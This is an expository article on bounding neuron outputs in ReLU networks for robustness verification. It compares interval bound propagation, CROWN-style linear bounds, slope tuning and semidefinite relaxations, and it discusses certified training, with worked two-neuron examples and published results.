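# Semidefinite relaxations for bounding neuron outputs in trained networks, compared with interval methods

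## What it means to bound a neuron's output

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing can only check a sample of them. In the usual case, a user takes one image, allows every change to its pixels up to some small limit, and asks whether an image classifier would give any of the changed images a different label. Proving that it would not requires guaranteed bounds on how large or small each neuron's output can become over the whole set. Interval arithmetic computes such bounds quickly. Linear bounds on each neuron are tighter, and semidefinite programs (convex optimisation problems over matrices) can give still tighter ones but require more computation.

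### The network and the set of inputs

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Layer k takes the vector x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases:

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

The entries of z⁽ᵏ⁾ are the pre-activations. Applying an activation function to each entry separately gives the activations. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The weights and biases are fixed after training, so only the input varies. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Its output f(x) contains one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

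Most of the literature uses one of two input sets, both centred on a fixed input x̂ such as a test image. The box, or ℓ∞ set, contains every x with |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ρ for each coordinate i, so each pixel may move by up to ρ whatever the other pixels do. The ball, or ℓ2 set, contains every x whose Euclidean distance from x̂ is at most ρ, so if one pixel moves by ρ, the others cannot move at all. For the same ρ, the box extends much further from x̂ than the ball does. Its corners lie √n·ρ from x̂ in n dimensions, which for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is 28 times the radius of the ball. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the ball is also the natural model for changes in a latent representation (the internal code from which a generative model builds an image).

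### The verification problem

Let i be the true class of x̂ and j some wrong class. Take c to be the vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, so that c·f(x) is the true class's score minus the wrong one's. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, state the verification problem as

minimise c·f(x) over all x in the input set.

If the minimum is non-negative for every wrong class j, no input in the set gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct class, and the network is robust at x̂. Some definitions require a strictly positive minimum, which also rules out ties. A ten-class classifier needs nine such minima per image.

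The same problem also gives bounds for hidden neurons. If we cut the network off at some layer and choose c to pick out one neuron, the minimum and maximum of its pre-activation are the tightest possible limits l and u on that value. Minimising the negative and flipping the sign gives the maximum. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how verifiers work through a network in this way, using the limits from earlier layers to compute those for later ones. They also note that a practical network can have millions of neurons, and hence millions of sub-problems, so each one must take little computation to solve.

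### A two-neuron example

A network small enough to solve by hand will serve for comparing methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and an output y that adds the two activations. The input set is a box with centre 0 and ρ = 1, and the goal is to find the largest value of y over this box. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its pre-activation through) or inactive (it returns 0). This gives four cases, and in each one y is a linear function of the inputs.

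| z₁ | z₂ | y in this case | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2. The network reaches it along the whole edge x₁ = 1, where increasing x₂ raises one activation and lowers the other by the same amount.

### Why the exact problem is hard

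Four cases are easy to list, but each unstable neuron can double the number, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases. A ReLU neuron is unstable when the limits on its pre-activation satisfy l < 0 < u, because these limits do not determine its sign over the input set. Both neurons in the example are unstable, since each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2]. A neuron with l ≥ 0 passes its pre-activation on unchanged, and one with u ≤ 0 always returns 0, so neither needs a case distinction.

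Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, or about 10⁹⁰ conceivable sign patterns. Their solver could ignore most of these patterns and proved several properties. Salman and colleagues note that finding the smallest harmful change to one input of a network of that size can still take several hours.

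Most exact verifiers now use branch-and-bound. They first compute a quick bound for the whole problem. If that bound is inconclusive, they pick an unstable neuron, split the problem into one half with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0, and bound each half. If a bound is still negative after every unstable neuron has been split, the verifier can construct a counterexample, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains. A survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, estimates that exact methods can in practice handle roughly 10⁵ neurons if the network was trained for verification, and about 10⁴ neurons in about six layers if it was not.

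*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a single ReLU is unstable is NP-hard. The problem is hard because a hidden neuron's pre-activation is itself the output of a smaller network. In practice, l and u come from an approximate method, and a neuron counts as unstable when zero lies between them, so loose limits can make stable neurons count as unstable.

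### Relaxations and sound bounds

The equation x = ReLU(z) makes the problem difficult because its graph is a bent line, so the set of all points that satisfy such equations is not convex. A relaxation replaces that set with a larger one, usually convex, over which optimisation is easy. The larger set contains every computation of the network, along with some points the network could never produce. Adding candidates cannot raise a minimum, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true one, and if it is non-negative, the true minimum is too. If the problem is a maximisation, as in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026), the relaxed maximum is an upper bound on the true one.

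A bound is sound if it holds for every input in the set. It is tighter the closer it is to the true extreme value, and exact if it equals that value. In the example, the maximum of y is 2, so y ≤ 3 is sound but loose by 1, y ≤ 2 is exact, and y ≤ 1.9 is unsound.

A sound verifier is reliable when it certifies a network, but its failure to certify one is inconclusive. A relaxed minimum below zero may mean that the network has a harmful input, or only that the relaxation is loose, and the bound alone does not distinguish the two cases. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method could certify. They also warn that some verifiers that are sound on paper are unsound in floating-point arithmetic, and that an adversary can exploit the rounding errors.

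### Linear programs, semidefinite programs and duality

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear function of some variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each row of the table above is a linear program. The second row maximises x₁ + x₂ subject to −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Enclosing the graph of each unstable ReLU in a few linear inequalities gives a single linear program for the whole network, with no cases. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, but this can still take a long time. Li and colleagues report several hours to several days per image for a typical network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

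A semidefinite program optimizes a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix M, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the requirement that M be positive semidefinite. M is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalue or, equivalently, if v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d), this means a ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and ad ≥ b². The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) meets these conditions, but the one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) does not, since v = (1, −1) gives v·Mv = −2. For the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, X), the conditions reduce to X ≥ x², a curved constraint that no finite list of linear inequalities can reproduce. This inequality relaxes the equation X = x². The semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU network builds on this, with matrix entries that stand for products of neuron values and so record how the neurons vary together.

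Duality replaces the search for an optimum with a search for a proof of a bound. In the second row of the table, adding the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, which proves the bound without any search over inputs. In general, one multiplies each constraint by a non-negative number, its multiplier, and adds the results so that the objective appears on the left and a constant on the right. (A semidefinite constraint has a positive semidefinite matrix as its multiplier.) The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the best bound. Any admissible multipliers give a valid bound, a property called weak duality, so a verifier can stop its search early and still use the bound it has. Poor multipliers give a looser bound. For example, with weight 1.5 on x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.5 on −x₁ ≤ 1, the sum is x₁ ≤ 2, and the bound on x₁ + x₂ worsens to 3. Strong duality means that the best multipliers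 give a bound equal to the optimum of the original problem. Salman and colleagues proved it, under mild conditions, for relaxations that enclose each layer's activation function between a convex and a concave bound. For the unrelaxed, non-convex problem, a gap can remain between the best dual bound and the optimum.

### Attacks as a yardstick

When the true minimum of c·f(x) over the input set is out of reach, an attack can help show how tight a lower bound is. The attack searches the set for an input that makes c·f(x) small. Any input it finds is real, so the value there is at least the true minimum. The true minimum therefore lies between the relaxation's bound and the attack's best value, and the gap between them limits how loose the bound can be. If the attack finds a negative value, it has found a misclassified input.

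The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update for the box as

x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇L)),

where L is a loss that grows as the network's answer gets worse, α is the step size, and Π moves a point that has left the input set back into it. Since the result depends on the starting point, one repeats the search from many random starts.

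In the two-neuron example, whether an attack that tries to maximise y succeeds depends on where it starts. If z₁ or z₂ is positive at the start, following the gradient leads to the edge x₁ = 1, where y = 2. In the quarter of the box where both pre-activations are negative, y is constant at 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. On networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 10⁵ random starts around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that better optima are hard to find with gradients, though they granted that isolated ones may exist.

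The gap between the two sides can be wide. In Salman and colleagues' box experiments, the smallest harmful radius PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the best layer-by-layer relaxation of the kind they studied could certify.

Over a whole test set, the corresponding measure is verified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust over the entire input set. It cannot exceed the share that the network still classifies correctly under a PGD attack. For a small MNIST network under ball perturbations with ρ = 1, Chiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that this upper bound was 54% on 200 images and that a full semidefinite verifier certified 53%. Those figures would put the true number of robust images between 106 and 108. In 2026, however, Chiu and colleagues gave the upper bound for this network as 50.5%, or 101 images,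 although they used the same networks, radii and settings as the earlier work and seven of the nine upper bounds agree exactly. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, but not below the 106 images that a sound verifier has certified. Either the two evaluations differed in some detail, or one of the figures is wrong.

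## Interval arithmetic and the correlations it discards

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer from the input set to the output. It takes little more computation than running the network, so developers can also use it during training. However, the bounds contain no information about how neurons in the same layer vary together, so they can become very loose.

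### The propagation rule

The rule for a weighted sum is simplest in terms of each interval's centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. For a layer z = Wx + b, the new centres and radii are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −3, bias 1 and two inputs in [0, 1] has centre 2(0.5) − 3(0.5) + 1 = 0.5 and radius 2(0.5) + 3(0.5) = 2.5, so its pre-activation lies in [−2, 3]. The negative weight shifts the centre down, but it widens the interval as much as a positive weight of the same size would. Since ReLU never decreases, the limits on its output are simply ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

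Interval arithmetic needs two matrix-vector products per layer, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their radii, while an ordinary run of the network needs one. For a network of L layers with w neurons each, Li and colleagues give the complexity as O(Lw²), compared with O(Lw³) for methods that propagate linear bounds.

At the output, the verifier needs a lower bound on the true class's score minus a wrong one's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, subtract the wrong score's upper limit from the true score's lower limit. Multiplying the vector c from the verification problem into the last weight matrix first gives a tighter bound. If the two scores are 3a and 2a for some activation a in [0, 1], subtracting the limits gives a lower bound of −2, while simplifying 3a − 2a to a gives the exact bound, 0.

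### The two-neuron example

In the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ then have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they lie in [−2, 2] and their ReLUs lie in [0, 2]. IBP therefore bounds y by 4, twice the true maximum.

All the bounds before the final addition are exact. The pre-activation z₁ reaches 2 at the input (1, 1), and z₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1), but they cannot both be 2 at the same input because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that the network can produce fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, whose area is 8. IBP replaces it with the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], whose area is 16, and the bound of 4 comes from the corner (2, 2), which is outside the diamond. Linear bounds reduce this to 3, and a semidefinite relaxation reduces it to 2.414.

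Interval arithmetic's loss of correlations is known as the dependency problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates it with x − x. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two copies of x as if they could take different values.

An interval bound therefore depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Baader and colleagues show two ReLU networks that agree at every input, yet over [0, 1] one has the interval bound [0, 1.5] and the other the exact [0, 1]. We can repair the two-neuron example in a similar way by adding one more neuron:

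y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y).

Since y never exceeds 2 on the box, y′ = y there. But IBP now bounds 2 − y within [−2, 2], its ReLU within [0, 2], and y′ within [0, 2], which is exact. Adding this neuron requires already knowing that the maximum of y is 2.

IBP's bounds are exact for a single first-layer pre-activation over a box with centre x̂ and half-width ρ. To maximise w·x + b, one raises each input with a positive weight and lowers each input with a negative weight as far as the box allows. The box allows all these changes at once, so the maximum equals IBP's upper bound, w·x̂ + b + ρ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

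If the perturbations form a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, the inputs cannot all change by ρ at once. IBP must first enclose the ball in a box, so it gives the pre-activation the same radius as above, ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. The true radius is ρ times the Euclidean length of w. When all n weights have equal size, IBP's radius is too large by a factor of √n, because the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. IBP's bounds can therefore be very loose under ball perturbations even before the first ReLU.

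### How the error grows with depth

From the second layer on, each neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which usually depend on the same pixels. IBP encloses these outputs in a new box at every layer and uses each box to compute the next.

To isolate this effect, suppose that large biases keep all pre-activations positive, so every ReLU passes its input through. The true radii after three layers are |W₃W₂W₁|r, but IBP computes |W₃||W₂||W₁|r. Because IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, positive and negative paths from the same input cannot cancel. If every layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), as the first layer of the example does, two layers map x to 2x. The true radius doubles every two layers, while IBP's doubles every layer. IBP's interval is therefore 32 times too wide after 10 layers and 1,024 times too wide after 20.

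The error may grow more slowly than this in a real network, although *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) also notes that it can grow exponentially with depth. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) reports the widths of pre-activation intervals on a standard set of MNIST verification problems, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. The average width was 2,028 with IBP, 96 with CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, and 12.4 with a much slower method that solves an optimisation problem with integer variables for each neuron. The slower method's bounds are also sound, so the true average width is at most 12.4, and IBP's average is at least 160 times the true one.

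Of about 756 neurons per problem, interval bound propagation (IBP) left 634 unstable, while the slow method left 102. Tighter bounds would therefore settle the sign of more than 500 neurons that branch-and-bound might have to split if it used IBP's bounds.

### What intervals can certify in principle

All of this concerns networks that are already trained. Baader and colleagues proved that there is always some network that does the same job and has tight interval bounds. For any continuous function f on a compact (closed and bounded) set and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network such that, for every box inside the set, IBP's lower and upper limits on the network's output are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f over that box. The special case where each box is a single point is the classical universal approximation theorem, which states that networks can approximate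 any continuous function.

Baader and colleagues prove this by constructing the network. They cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build one subnetwork for each slice. Every subnetwork ends in a clipping step like the extra neuron above, so its interval is never wider than its slice. For a given box, most slices lie wholly below or above the values of f, and IBP computes the outputs of their subnetworks exactly. At most two slices at each end of f's range over the box contribute an error, so the error at each end is at most δ.

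A trained classifier is a continuous function, so by the theorem some other network matches its accuracy and has nearly exact interval bounds. The theorem does not limit the size of that network or provide a way to train it. The construction places its building blocks on a fine grid over the input space, and with only two grid points per pixel, a grid for MNIST images would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this line of work to networks that compute with rounded numbers.

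Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved impossibility results. The main one uses only three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can at best be robust at every radius below 1 around each point. No feed-forward ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove this for all three points and all those radii.

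The proof uses the points where the output changes sign. If the classifier is robust at every radius below 1, its output must be 0 at both −1 and 1 by continuity. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two such points, there is a smaller input interval strictly between them for which IBP's output interval contains that value. Here the value is 0, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive on that smaller interval, even though it is.

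The two results may seem to conflict, but a small family of networks shows how they fit together. For k ≥ 1, let

fₖ(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k·ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/k).

With k = 1 this is 1 − |x|. For every k the output is positive exactly when |x| < 1, so the network is robust at every radius below 1 around all three points. Around 0, though, IBP allows for both ReLUs being large at once, so it can prove robustness only for radii below 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.95 for k = 10. Increasing k brings this limit arbitrarily close to 1, but no network reaches it. Baader and colleagues' theorem allows the network to depend on the tolerance, whereas Mirman and colleagues require one network to succeed at all radii.

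Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best verified accuracy at the time, about 60%, and the best ordinary accuracy, above 95%. That claim seems too strong. A benchmark tests networks at one fixed radius, and as long as images of different classes are more than twice that radius apart, the earlier theorem guarantees that a network IBP can certify exists. The gap must then come from the limited size of the networks or from training that fails to find the right weights.

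Their second theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between +1 and −1 that the network must output exactly. For any α between 0 and 1, IBP can't prove any such network robust at radius α around ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Yet Mirman and colleagues give a formula for networks with one hidden layer that are robust around those points. They also cite a proof that two hidden layers are enough for interval-certifiable approximation, so adding a second hidden layer removes the obstacle.

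### Training a network to have tight intervals

In practice, developers look for such networks by making the interval bound part of the training objective. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Gowal and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018. For each training image, one runs IBP over the box, takes the lower limit of the true class's score and the upper limits of the others, and computes the usual classification loss from these worst-case scores. This verified loss is an upper bound on the loss at any input in the box. Gowal and colleagues minimised

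κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(verified loss),

lowering κ from 1 to 0 while raising the box's radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. Because IBP consists of matrix products and ReLUs, gradient descent can adjust the weights to shrink the intervals directly.

Baader and colleagues report that the method reached 32.04% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 (8 of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel), with 49.49% ordinary accuracy. Later methods also use the loss at inputs that an attack finds. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack's loss and the verified loss, while SABR runs IBP on a smaller box around the attacked input. These training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the final proofs remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network over the full box.

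Balauca and colleagues list the following results, in per cent, for networks with 13 to 17 million weights. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.87 | 98.26 | 98.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 63.24 | 64.41 |
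| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 19.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 28.49 |

The last two columns show how easy these networks are to verify. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with plain IBP, the true share of robust images lies between 55.99% and 56.10%, so verification leaves only 0.11% of images undecided. But the network misclassifies nearly a third of unmodified images, whereas ordinary training exceeds 95% accuracy. MTL-IBP raises accuracy on unmodified images by 11 points and verified accuracy by 7, but leaves slightly more images undecided.

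Kaulen and colleagues confirm that in 2026 the best training methods still use IBP, and that the resulting networks still classify unmodified images far less accurately than ordinary networks do. Their systematic search over each method's training settings often found better combinations of ordinary and verified accuracy than earlier work had reported. When all methods were tuned alike, the progress of recent years was much smaller than published comparisons suggested, especially at larger radii. Of the two leading methods, SABR was generally better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Melis and colleagues report further gains from training the network to match the outputs of a second network that was trained against attacks, again with an IBP term in the loss.

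### Why tighter relaxations have trained worse networks

Training with tighter bounds can produce a network with lower verified robustness, even though tighter bounds overestimate the worst-case loss by less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations, using each one for both training and verification, at radius 0.3. IBP verified 86.8% of test images and CROWN 70.2%, although CROWN is far tighter on ordinary networks. The hBox relaxation, which is provably tighter than IBP, verified 83.7%. They also proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best verified robustness that any choice of weights can achieve with it is at least as high. The relaxation itself therefore can't explain why hBox did worse than IBP, so gradient descent must have found worse weights.

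Jovanović and colleagues trace this to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights. The first is discontinuity. For example, the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable w between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] from below by a straight line, either 0 or z, depending on whether −l or u is larger. As w rises past 0, the line switches from 0 to z, and the lower bound drops from 1 to 0. The gradient just before a jump doesn't reflect it. IBP's bounds never jump, and in this example they are exact.

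The second property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while CROWN's are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. These ratios can create many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

A correlation across five relaxations would be weak evidence for this explanation, because the relaxations differ in many ways. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled test with deliberately loosened versions of IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount, which kept it continuous. The others widened intervals by less, so they were strictly tighter, but they introduced jumps. At one level of loosening, the continuous version reached 80.0% verified robustness, a tighter version with few jumps reached 81.8%, and a tighter version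 with very many jumps reached only 57.0%. In that last case, the jumps outweighed the benefit of tightness.

Balauca and colleagues instead smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens poor local optima. Without smoothing, a small CIFAR-10 network trained with DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN, reached 36.72% verified accuracy at radius 2/255, below IBP's 37.69%. With smoothing it reached 38.95%. At radius 8/255 the smoothed version reached only 22.19%, compared with IBP's 25.72%, so smoothing does not remove the paradox at every radius.

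A form of smoothing that needs less compute worked on a larger network of 1.25 million weights, where it gave 59.34% verified accuracy at radius 2/255, against 56.36% for MTL-IBP. Both figures are below the 63.24% that MTL-IBP achieves on the 17-million-weight network in the table. Balauca and colleagues could not train that network with the tighter bounds because calculating them at every step required too much compute.

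## Linear bounds with a slope and an offset for each neuron

A linear bound g·z + h on a neuron's output, with slope g and offset h, keeps the dependence on the pre-activation z that interval arithmetic discards. When a verifier adds up these bounds over a layer, terms from the same input can cancel, which often makes the result much tighter. Each unstable neuron needs one line above its ReLU and one below it, and finding either line is a small optimisation problem.

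### The line above a ReLU

Suppose that z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The aim is to find the line that stays above the ReLU on this interval and leaves the least area between the two:

minimise the integral of g·z + h − ReLU(z) from l to u, subject to g·z + h ≥ ReLU(z) for every z in [l, u].

The variables are g and h. The integral equals g(u² − l²)/2 + h(u − l) − u²/2, which is linear in both. Each value of z adds one constraint, also linear in g and h, so this is a convex program with infinitely many constraints. Three of them are enough. The ReLU is straight on [l, 0] and on [0, u], so its distance from the line is linear on each piece, and a linear function that is non-negative at both ends of a piece is non-negative in between. The conditions therefore need checking only at l, 0 and u:

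g·l + h ≥ 0, h ≥ 0 and g·u + h ≥ u.

This leaves a linear program with two variables and three constraints. Dividing the area by the fixed width u − l turns the objective, up to a constant, into the height of the line at the midpoint of the interval. That height is the average of the heights at l and u, which the first and third constraints force to be at least 0 and u. The average is therefore at least u/2, and it equals u/2 only if both constraints hold with equality. Solving the two equations gives

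g = u/(u − l) and h = −ul/(u − l).

The offset is positive because l is negative, so the constraint at 0 holds too. For l = −1 and u = 3, the slope and the offset are both 0.75. The line 0.75z + 0.75 meets the ReLU at z = −1, where both are 0, and at z = 3, where both are 3. The gap is widest at z = 0, where it is 0.75.

Any other valid upper line is at least as high at l and at u, and so everywhere between them. This line is therefore always the best upper line, and the verifier doesn't need to tune it.

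### The line below, and the triangle relaxation

For the lower line, the same program runs with the inequalities reversed and maximizes the line's height at the midpoint, where it can't be higher than the ReLU. The line z reaches the ReLU there when the midpoint is positive (u > −l), and the line 0 reaches it when the midpoint is negative (u < −l). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which picks its lower line by this rule and uses z in a tie. On [−1, 3] it picks z, which leaves an area of 0.5 between the line and the ReLU, whereas the line 0 would leave 4.5.

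Unlike the upper line, the lower line with the least area is not always the best. The line z is exact for positive z and the line 0 is exact for negative z, so the better choice depends on which inputs matter for the output. Any line α·z with α from 0 to 1 is valid, since α·l ≤ 0 at the left end, the line and the ReLU are both 0 at z = 0, and α·u ≤ u at the right end. A valid line with a slope above 1 lies below the line z on the whole interval, and one with a negative slope lies below the line 0. The only lower lines worth using therefore have a slope from 0 to 1 and an offset of 0.

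Combining the upper line with both extreme lower lines gives the triangle relaxation. For an activation a = ReLU(z), it requires

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. Imposing them on every unstable neuron gives a linear program for the whole network, called the triangle LP.

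### Substituting the lines backward

With only one upper and one lower line per neuron, a verifier can bound the output without a linear-programming solver. To find a lower bound on c·f(x), CROWN works from the output to the input:

1. Write the objective as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant.
2. Replace each activation with a line: the lower line if its weight is positive, the upper line if its weight is negative. Either replacement can only lower the sum.
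3. Replace each pre-activation with the weighted sum of the previous layer's activations that defines it, and collect like terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function A·x + d that lies below c·f(x) on the whole input set.
5. Minimise that function over the input set. For a box with centre x̂ and half-width ρ, the minimum is A·x̂ + d − ρ(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|). For a ball of radius ρ, the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum of absolute values.

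An upper bound needs the opposite choice of lines in step 2 and a maximum in step 5.

In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so the upper line has slope 2/4 and offset 4/4. Each ReLU is at most z/2 + 1. Both weights in y are positive, so adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. This is tighter than the interval arithmetic bound of 4 because x₂ cancels in step 3. The true maximum is 2.

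CROWN must also run a backward pass from every hidden layer to compute the limits l and u for that layer's neurons. For m layers of n neurons each, this raises the total running time from O(mn³) for a single pass to O(m²n³). Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about a minute on one processor core for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

They also compared CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line with that of an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Over 100 images, CROWN's rule increased the average certified radius by 19 to 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

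### Tuning the slopes

CROWN's rule considers one neuron at a time, so it can choose badly for the network as a whole. An example is the extended network y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), which always equals y on the box and for which interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum, 2. Linear bounds place y between 0 and 3, so the last ReLU's pre-activation, 2 − y, lies in [−1, 2]. An upper bound on y′ needs a lower line for this ReLU, and α(2 − y) gives

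y′ ≤ 2 − α(2 − y) ≤ 2 − 2α + α(x₁ + 2) = 2 + α·x₁ ≤ 2 + α.

Because 2 is larger than 1, CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of 3, worse than the bound from interval arithmetic. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 2.

α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the lower slopes of all unstable neurons as variables. In the notation of Chiu and colleagues, the bound is

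the maximum over α in [0, 1] of the minimum over x in the input set of g(α)·x + h(α),

where g(α) and h(α) are the coefficients that backward substitution produces. Step 5 gives the inner minimum in closed form, so a program can compute how it changes with each slope. It then moves every α a little in the direction that raises the bound, resets any value outside [0, 1] to the nearest end, and repeats. This is projected gradient ascent. For an upper bound, the program lowers the bound instead. In the example, the bound 2 + α falls as α falls, so α moves from 1 to 0 and stops there.

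Every α in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps. With l and u fixed, the slopes correspond to the multipliers in the dual of the triangle LP, and the best slopes give the LP's optimum. α-CROWN can also give tighter bounds than that LP, because the limits on later hidden neurons come from bound propagation and depend on the slopes in earlier layers. α-CROWN can tighten these limits along with the output bound, while an LP solver takes them as fixed. For this reason, the α,β-CROWN team did not use an LP solver to tighten bounds in the 2021 contest, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

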